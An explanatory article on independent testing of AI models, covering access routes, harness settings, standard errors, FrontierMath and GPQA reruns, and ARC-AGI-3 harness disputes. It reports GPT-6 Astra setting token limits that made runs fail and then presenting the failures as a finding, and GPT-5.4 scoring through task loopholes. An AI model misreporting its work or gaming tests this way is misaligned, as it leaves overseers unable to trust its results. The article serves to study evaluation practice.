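# Independent capability measurement of AI models through public APIs and open weights

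## Who tests released AI models and how a score is produced

Independent capability measurement is the testing of an AI model by someone other than the company or laboratory that trained it. Developers publish their own test scores when they release a model. Once the public can call the model over the internet or download it, outsiders can run the same tests or different ones and publish the results. These independent evaluators range from government institutes to websites where anyone can vote.

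In October 2026, staff at the research organisation Epoch AI gave leading models tasks they regularly do themselves, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test a month later of six models, including newer versions of both leaders, in which none met the employee standard.

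Much outside testing repeats a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, on which the developer has already published a score. Testers repeat it because the developer has an interest in the result. In a keynote summarised by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described the usual practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, gives milder reasons, saying that outsiders can confirm a claim, bring independent methods and add expertise. Developers' scores sometimes differ from those of outside testers. Anthropic claimed 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a science benchmark where Epoch AI measured 55%.

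### Kinds of independent evaluator

Benchmarking hubs run the same benchmarks on many models and publish the results in one place. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a hub that keeps the prompt, the response and the score for every question, so readers can check individual answers.

Vote-based rankings use people's preferences instead of an answer key. On the website Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings then turns the votes into a ranking.

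Universities also test models, and often study the testing itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The collection of runs has since grown, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from 54 models.

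Non-profit evaluators such as METR focus on abilities that matter for safety. METR estimates the length of task an agent can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do related work. Such bodies from nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice for outside testers.

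Independent evaluators can still have ties to developers. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to model laboratories and other customers. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its coding agent. That request may well help testers find more of what the models can do, but it also gives the developer some influence over the test.

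### Four routes to a model

What an evaluator can find out depends heavily on how it reaches the model.

| Route | What the tester controls | What stays hidden | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API: a paid programming interface open to any customer | Prompts, tools, number of runs, many settings | The model's parameters, the filters around it, changes on the server | The developer or the hosting company |
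| Chat product: an app or website such as ChatGPT | The messages and a few menu choices | All of the above, plus the company's standing instructions and many settings | The company that runs the product |
| Open weights: trained parameters that anyone can download | Everything about how the model runs, including further training | The training data and the developer's own test set-up | Nobody, once the tester has a copy |
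| Arranged access: terms that a developer grants to chosen evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the agreement leaves out | The developer |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into three levels by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and sees only the outputs, as customers of an API or a chat product do. Grey-box access also exposes some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Downloaded weights give the tester white-box access, which exposes the whole model, including its internal activity.

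Testers who use public services also face safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block or redirect them. In some services, a weaker model then answers instead of the one the tester asked, which is called a fallback. Charnock and colleagues warn that these safeguards can obscure what a model is able to do, and that rate limits can leave a tester with too few answers for a sound result. A developer can agree to remove both obstacles, for instance by offering a version without filters or access before release. Testers often have little time under such arrangements. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

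Testers can lose access to a model abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers could not repeat or finish tests until both models returned on 1 July. Arena removes a model from its ranking if the model's API does not stay open for at least 30 days after launch, under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

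### From prompt to score

GPQA Diamond is a convenient benchmark for following a single question because few of its parts can vary. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%. The benchmark's makers kept only questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

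The evaluator first chooses the exact model version, since one product name can cover several. With open weights, the hosting company also matters, because hosts may store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, or accept only shorter texts, which changes how the model performs.

The question next passes through the harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory handling, token limits and retries. For GPQA Diamond, the harness is little more than a template that wraps the question, yet Epoch AI found a different template in each of the four public implementations it compared. The default temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks its words, was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the last. The harness matters far more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, changing only the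 harness shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers that more effort generally improves performance and costs more. Testers can't safely assume that it improves performance for agents, since Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

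The token limit is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may produce. If it is too low, the model stops before it reaches an answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, but some hosts allow fewer. In Epoch's office test, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a finding about those models. For long tasks, there may be no natural limit to choose. OpenAI cites a UK government cyber test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

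After the model replies, a small program extracts the answer, usually by searching for a fixed phrase such as "Answer: C". A correct answer in the wrong format scores zero. For this reason, Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs, ten points below random guessing.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the grader compares the model's letter with the answer key. Other benchmarks run the model's code against a set of checks, or ask a second AI model to judge a free-form answer, and the choice of judge can change the score. Graders also miss cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed successes the model had obtained through loopholes in the tasks.

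Finally the evaluator averages. For most models Epoch puts all 198 questions 16 times and reports the mean.

Elicitation means finding the settings, prompts and tools that bring out what a model can do. The right approach depends on the claim being made. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness for a claim about what a system can achieve, and shared conditions for a comparison between systems. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells testers to tune on one part of a benchmark and report results from another.

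Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise the model's score without improving its ability, even when the test is run correctly. The main defence is a private test set, which the evaluator keeps unpublished. The questions are only partly secret if the evaluator tests the model through an API, because they must be sent to the API's operator.

### The standard error of a score

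Even without mistakes or contamination, a score contains chance. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, on one run, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by the number of questions, 198, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends roughly twice that in each direction, from about 80% to 90%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

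This error has two sources, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates. Prediction noise arises because a model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Data noise arises because the questions are a sample: the makers could have written 198 others, just as good, and the model might have found them easier or harder. If an evaluator runs every question K times and averages, the squared standard error becomes

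SE² = ( data variance + prediction variance / K ) / n

K divides only the prediction variance. Repetition therefore wears down the run-to-run noise and leaves the noise from having few questions where it was.

Suppose a model always answers the same 85% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. Sixteen runs give identical scores, so the standard error stays at 2.5 points. If a second model instead has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, sixteen runs cut its standard error to a quarter, about 0.6 points. Real models fall between these extremes. A tester who counts 16 × 198 answers as 3,168 separate questions will get 0.6 points for both models, which is only about a quarter of the correct value for the first. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) cites earlier work in which the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one.

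Data noise matters for any claim about a model's ability in science at large. NIST, the US standards agency, has used results from 22 models, reached through APIs, to show how to estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions asked. Data noise matters much less when an evaluator reruns the developer's test, because both scores then rest on the same 198 questions. If the model and procedure are also the same, the scores can differ only because of run-to-run noise, and averaging many runs makes the comparison quite precise.

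Rankings of different models are less certain. If the tester knows only the total scores, two models near 85% on GPQA Diamond must differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing results question by question can detect smaller gaps, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. For a coding benchmark of 164 questions, Wang estimates the smallest detectable gap at 11 points from totals alone, and at 2 to 4 points with paired questions and averaged runs. Chance can also explain gaps on large benchmarks. Chandrahas re-examined a published table of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. He had only totals, so a paired analysis might show that some of those three gaps are significant.

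### What a gap between two scores can mean

When two scores differ by more than chance can explain, the models tested may be different. The public version may not be the one the developer tested, a host may serve a degraded copy, or safeguards may block some answers. The tests may also differ despite sharing a name. For example, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified on o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. The remaining possibility is a different procedure, such as another harness, a lower reasoning effort, a tighter token limit or a stricter rule for extracting answers. Epoch suspected that evaluation settings explained the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but could not identify which ones, since those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

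The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores and to investigate any substantial discrepancy. This catches real faults, but an evaluator who looks for errors only when the scores disagree will tend to arrive at a score close to the developer's.

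## Epoch AI's reruns: agreement on GPQA Diamond, disagreement on FrontierMath

Epoch AI has compared its measurements with developers' published scores on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, it found no significant difference for any of the eight models it compared. On FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 scored about 10% in Epoch's test, four months after OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25%.

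### How Epoch runs its tests

Epoch AI runs its Benchmarking Hub on Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models, and keeps the settings the same across models. On GPQA Diamond, it leaves the temperature at the API's default, uses no system prompt, shows the model no worked examples, and asks it to reason before answering. The Hub also lists scores from outside sources, mostly official leaderboards, and Epoch relies on the leaderboards' maintainers to verify those scores.

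Anyone can download the scores and read the task code, which Epoch describes as extremely close to the code it ran. A CAPTCHA keeps training-data scrapers out of the answer logs. The FrontierMath logs cover only ten public problems because the rest are secret, so outsiders cannot check most of a FrontierMath score.

The error bars on the Hub's charts extend only one standard error in each direction, about half the width of the usual 95% range.

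Technical failures can also lower an outside score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several cases. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 48 hardest problems, three attempts still failed after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. Eight of 48 attempts with Grok 4 hit API errors. Grok's developer, xAI, paid for that evaluation and supplied computing credits, but Epoch kept editorial control and published the score of 2%.

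### Eight claims on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own score with the published one for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
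| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch then ran a z-test on each model, which divides the gap by the standard error. For GPT-5:

z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55

If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 59% of the time. Epoch would have called a difference significant if that probability were below 5%, which requires a z above 1.96. The largest z values in the table are 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

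The test is too insensitive to support much of that conclusion, because it would miss inflation of a point or two. OpenAI could have claimed up to 88.8% for GPT-5 without a statistically significant gap, and Anthropic could have added more than six points to Epoch's score for Opus 4.1. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap is 0.7 points. Mistral had not published a GPQA Diamond score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Without Mistral, six of seven are higher and the average gap is 1.1 points. If high and low were equally likely, six or more out of seven would be high about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high, which could happen innocently if a developer used a prompt that suits its own model.

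The standard error in the test is also too large for this purpose. Epoch and the developers used the same 198 questions, so data noise should not count, yet it makes up most of Epoch's 2.2 points for GPT-5. A rough calculation separates the two parts, assuming that Epoch ran GPT-5 16 times, as it does most models:

data variance + prediction variance = 0.845 × 0.155 = 0.131

data variance + prediction variance / 16 = 198 × 0.022² = 0.096

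Subtracting one line from the other gives a prediction variance of about 0.037. The run-to-run error is then about 1.4 points for a single run and 0.3 points for an average of 16. If OpenAI's figure came from one run, ordinary run-to-run variation could explain a gap of 1.2 points. If OpenAI also averaged 16 runs, chance would rarely produce a gap above 1 point, and the two procedures or models probably differed slightly. Epoch's table does not give the number of runs behind each claim, so readers can't tell which case applies.

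Epoch also tested only one model per developer, which left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its ten-point gap. Epoch's standard error on that model was 3 points, so z is about 3.3 and the same test would have found a significant difference.

Failing to find a difference does not prove agreement. To show agreement, Epoch would have to choose a margin beforehand, say two points, and demonstrate that the true gap lies inside it. Standard errors of 2 to 3 points are too large for that. The comparison does make it unlikely that these eight developers grossly exaggerated their scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark where a tester has few settings to vary.

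### What OpenAI claimed for o3 and o3-mini

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Most of the problems would take a specialist several hours. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks the result. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2% of the problems (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). OpenAI had not released o3, so nobody outside the company could check the score yet. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but that Epoch could not vouch for it.

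A smaller model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, with high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code. OpenAI called the numbers provisional. Epoch tested o3-mini at high reasoning effort and measured 11%.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. Epoch published its FrontierMath results two days later, and Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored close to 10%. The newer and smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and even o3-mini scored higher than o3.

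Chance can't account for gaps of this size. OpenAI's scores came from a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems and Epoch's from one with 290, which gives standard errors for o3 of roughly 3.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. The standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap for o3 is four times that, and the gap for o3-mini is more than five times its standard error.

### Why the scores differed

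Epoch AI suggests that the results may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, gave the model more computing on each problem, or tested it on a different set of problems. The model released as o3 may also differ from the one OpenAI tested.

The change of problems alone can't explain the gap. Epoch's 10% means the released o3 solved about 29 of 290 problems. If the larger set kept the older 180 problems, o3 would have scored only 16% on them even if they included all 29 successes. For o3-mini, the same calculation gives at most 18%, against OpenAI's 32%. Epoch has since made ten problems public, and some may have been in the older set, but counting all ten as solved would raise these maximums only to about 22% and 23%.

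Epoch's harness also lets models run Python code, so access to Python isn't a difference between the two tests either. Epoch's tool saves nothing between calls and stops each call after 30 seconds, and OpenAI may have had a better one.

OpenAI attributed the discrepancy to the change of model. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company had optimised the released o3 to be cheaper, faster and more generally useful than the version it demonstrated in December. This is a reasonable explanation for o3 but a less convincing one for o3-mini, because OpenAI published the 32% score on the day it released that model.

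The evidence for extra computing is the most direct. Glazer had the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run and described them as extremely long. The model questioned its own reasoning, caught many of its mistakes and backtracked until it settled on an answer. Glazer was fairly sure that no public setting could reach that level. He also pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The lower scores are close to what Epoch later measured.

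Epoch's own token limit may have widened the gap a little by holding back o3 and o3-mini on some problems. The limit was about 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025, when Epoch raised it to one million because models were increasingly running out.

OpenAI's 25% was therefore probably a real result, but for a system that no customer could use. Some readers, including experts, wrongly took it as the level of the coming product. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 LessWrong post, says that Glazer first reacted to the December score by expecting o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post also reports trying o3-mini, whose claimed score was even higher, and knowing of no recent Olympiad problem that it could solve. It attributes this mainly to the kind of problem, since FrontierMath asks for a number or formula and the Olympiad asks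 for a proof.

### ARC Prize's tests of both versions of o3

ARC Prize, a non-profit, ran its own tests of both versions of o3. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, OpenAI gave ARC Prize access to the unreleased version, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% on a semi-private set of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

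The released o3 scored much lower than the preview on the same semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's. At high effort, the model returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left that result out of its ranking because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first, and the released o3's score on the full set at its highest setting is unknown.

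The evaluator and the puzzle set stayed the same, so neither can explain this drop. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that users could not get as much computing as the preview had used. It also said that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. Some of the preview's lead may therefore come from practice on similar puzzles. The scores can't show how much each change contributed, but they confirm that OpenAI had used the name o3 for two quite different systems.

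### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, the benchmark on which it announced its record. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside as a held-out set. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor.

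That permission came shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper, and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned only afterwards who had paid. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". The economist Paul Romer describes it in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* as a secret payment that bought privileged access.

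A developer with access to the problems could raise its score by training a model on them, or by using scores on them to choose between versions and settings. The Decoder reports that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the material, but outsiders have no way to check that it kept to this. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that breaking a written commitment would have exposed the company to more legal risk.

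The held-out set allows a partial check. Epoch was still finishing it in January 2025, too late to check the December claim, but has since used it on newer models. FrontierMath now has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder set, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, in early 2026 OpenAI had access to all 290 non-public problems in the base set and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports results for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which Epoch had to test by hand on the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out.

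| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved in the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If access had helped, scores would be higher in the middle column. They are higher only in Tiers 1–3, where the gap is 10 points with a standard error of nearly 8. With only 53 held-out problems in that group, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. In Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, but those problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage from access. These results show no sign that OpenAI benefited from its access, but they can't rule out a small effect, and they concern models released long after o3.

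OpenAI has become more precise about its settings. When it later claimed 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, it named the problem set and said it had turned on a Python tool and set reasoning effort to the maximum. Epoch had access to GPT-5.4 before release, so it could publish its own score immediately.

FrontierMath itself contained many errors. Epoch had earlier known of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. Scores rose across models while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors are unlikely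 to explain the gap for o3, since OpenAI and Epoch presumably used many of the same faulty problems, but the old percentages probably understated what the models could solve.

Secrecy may have helped the errors survive. It protects a benchmark against contamination, but it also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. Mistakes can go unnoticed even in published problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* identified a nonsensical formula in the first public sample problem, which had been online for four months.

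### How often a claim can be checked

Pairs of scores like these are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, covering 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of these combinations. Both the developer and an outsider had reported one for 180 of them, or about 0.4%. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the collection includes only what its contributors and automatic imports have picked up.

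Where such pairs exist, they are often hard to interpret. In the 180 cases, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature and token limit, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them, which is hardly enough to trace a discrepancy. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had used the same metric, and found differences above 5% in 94 of them. That threshold does not account for chance, and for six of the eight models in Epoch's GPQA Diamond comparison, a gap of five points would not have been statistically significant.

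Developers of open-weight models seldom include outside tests in their reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 such reports and found a third-party evaluation in eight. Language models classified the reports, and no human has checked the classifications. The sample also omits models without a linked paper, which tend to be the least documented. The criterion for counting an evaluation was lenient; the report on Mistral 7B counted because it mentions an independent human evaluation. The count excludes tests that outsiders published after a model's release.

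## ARC-AGI-3: how the test software changed the ranking

Outsiders could not tell how much of the gap in o3's FrontierMath scores came from the harness, because the model and the problems had probably changed too. The harness's effect is easier to isolate on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from ARC Prize, because testers ran the same models on the same questions in two harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in a comparison published by OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% in ARC Prize's tests.

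### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small puzzle games with several levels each. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment to find out how to win.

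Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test models through their APIs. It keeps the last 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human figure, and the model scores zero for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the game's score and the last for a third. The final score is the average over all games.

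Under this formula, a model that forgets what it has learned loses many points. It repeats experiments, which lowers its score by the square of the wasted effort, and it seldom reaches the late levels, where most of the points are.

A score of 100% means completing every level at about the median human pace or better, which is far more than most people manage. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who saw each game only once. Each game was completed by at least two people, but one public game was completed by only 2 of its 14 players. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48%.

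### Why ARC Prize chose a minimal harness

ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to show how close models are to general intelligence, so it tries to exclude help, such as a harness, designed for these particular games. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, so the model could evidently read the grids and send valid moves. The harness did not help on another game, where the model scored 0% with or without it.

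ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt stated that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could keep notes in it. The best score at launch was 0.5%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and attributes their failures to their reasoning. GPT-5.5, for example, kept proposing new theories of a game without committing to one. A model might also play this way because it can't see its reasoning from the previous move. OpenAI suggested this explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol two months later.

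ARC Prize also changed the common conditions when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, rewriting the prompt to explicitly invite the model to take notes. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

### OpenAI's objection

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of 30.2%. Five days later, on 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of the official harness.

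After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its record of early moves.

OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a conversation. When the conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. With retained reasoning and compaction both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%. It also produced a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move.

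OpenAI had an obvious motive to look for faults in a test on which its model did badly. But the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize itself later measured a large effect of the same kind.

Outside testers easily make this sort of mistake, called under-elicitation, in which they measure less than the model can do. Many of them use OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface because nearly every provider supports a version of it. Epoch AI collected developers' own figures for how much this can lower scores. OpenAI reported improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user.

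### Why 38.3% does not compare with 7.8% or 30.2%

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents OpenAI's new score alongside the two official ones. The scores come from different games and harnesses.

| Score | Model | Games | Harness | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 semi-private | Standard | Max |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | Standard | Max |
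| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | OpenAI's, with both settings | Max |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 55 semi-private | Standard | High |

Going from 7.8% to 38.3% looks like a fivefold gain. On the same games, the gain was threefold.

The comparison with Opus 5 is harder to correct because nobody can convert a public score into a semi-private one. In April, ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, which fits the April description. If the two settings also tripled its semi-private score, it would score about 22%, still behind Opus 5. If they added 25 points instead, it would score about 33%, ahead of Opus 5.

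With so few games, the standard error could be as large as 10 points for the 38.3% score and 6 points for the 30.2% score, so the 8-point lead would be weak evidence of a real difference even if the two sets of games were equally hard.

Opus 5 may also have had room to improve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one run on ARC-AGI-3, at high rather than maximum effort. NVIDIA later reported raising Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, a much more elaborate harness than OpenAI's two settings. A fair comparison in July would have required testing Opus 5 on the same public games with Anthropic's own context handling.

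It is also unclear whether the official harness treated the two developers equally. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's API.

### General settings and purpose-built software

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that harnesses are still not allowed if they were built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. General API settings are acceptable if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

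This rule excludes the harnesses that ARC Prize's hired researchers built and allows OpenAI's two settings. But it can't exclude help from training. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar games, and an outsider with API access can see only that the model plays well.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic had trained Opus 5, which it developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on this type of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback and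 that the results did not rule out broader gains in reasoning. The Witness results can't settle the question because they don't show what Anthropic trained on.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness again kept only the notes the model chose to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort.

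| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
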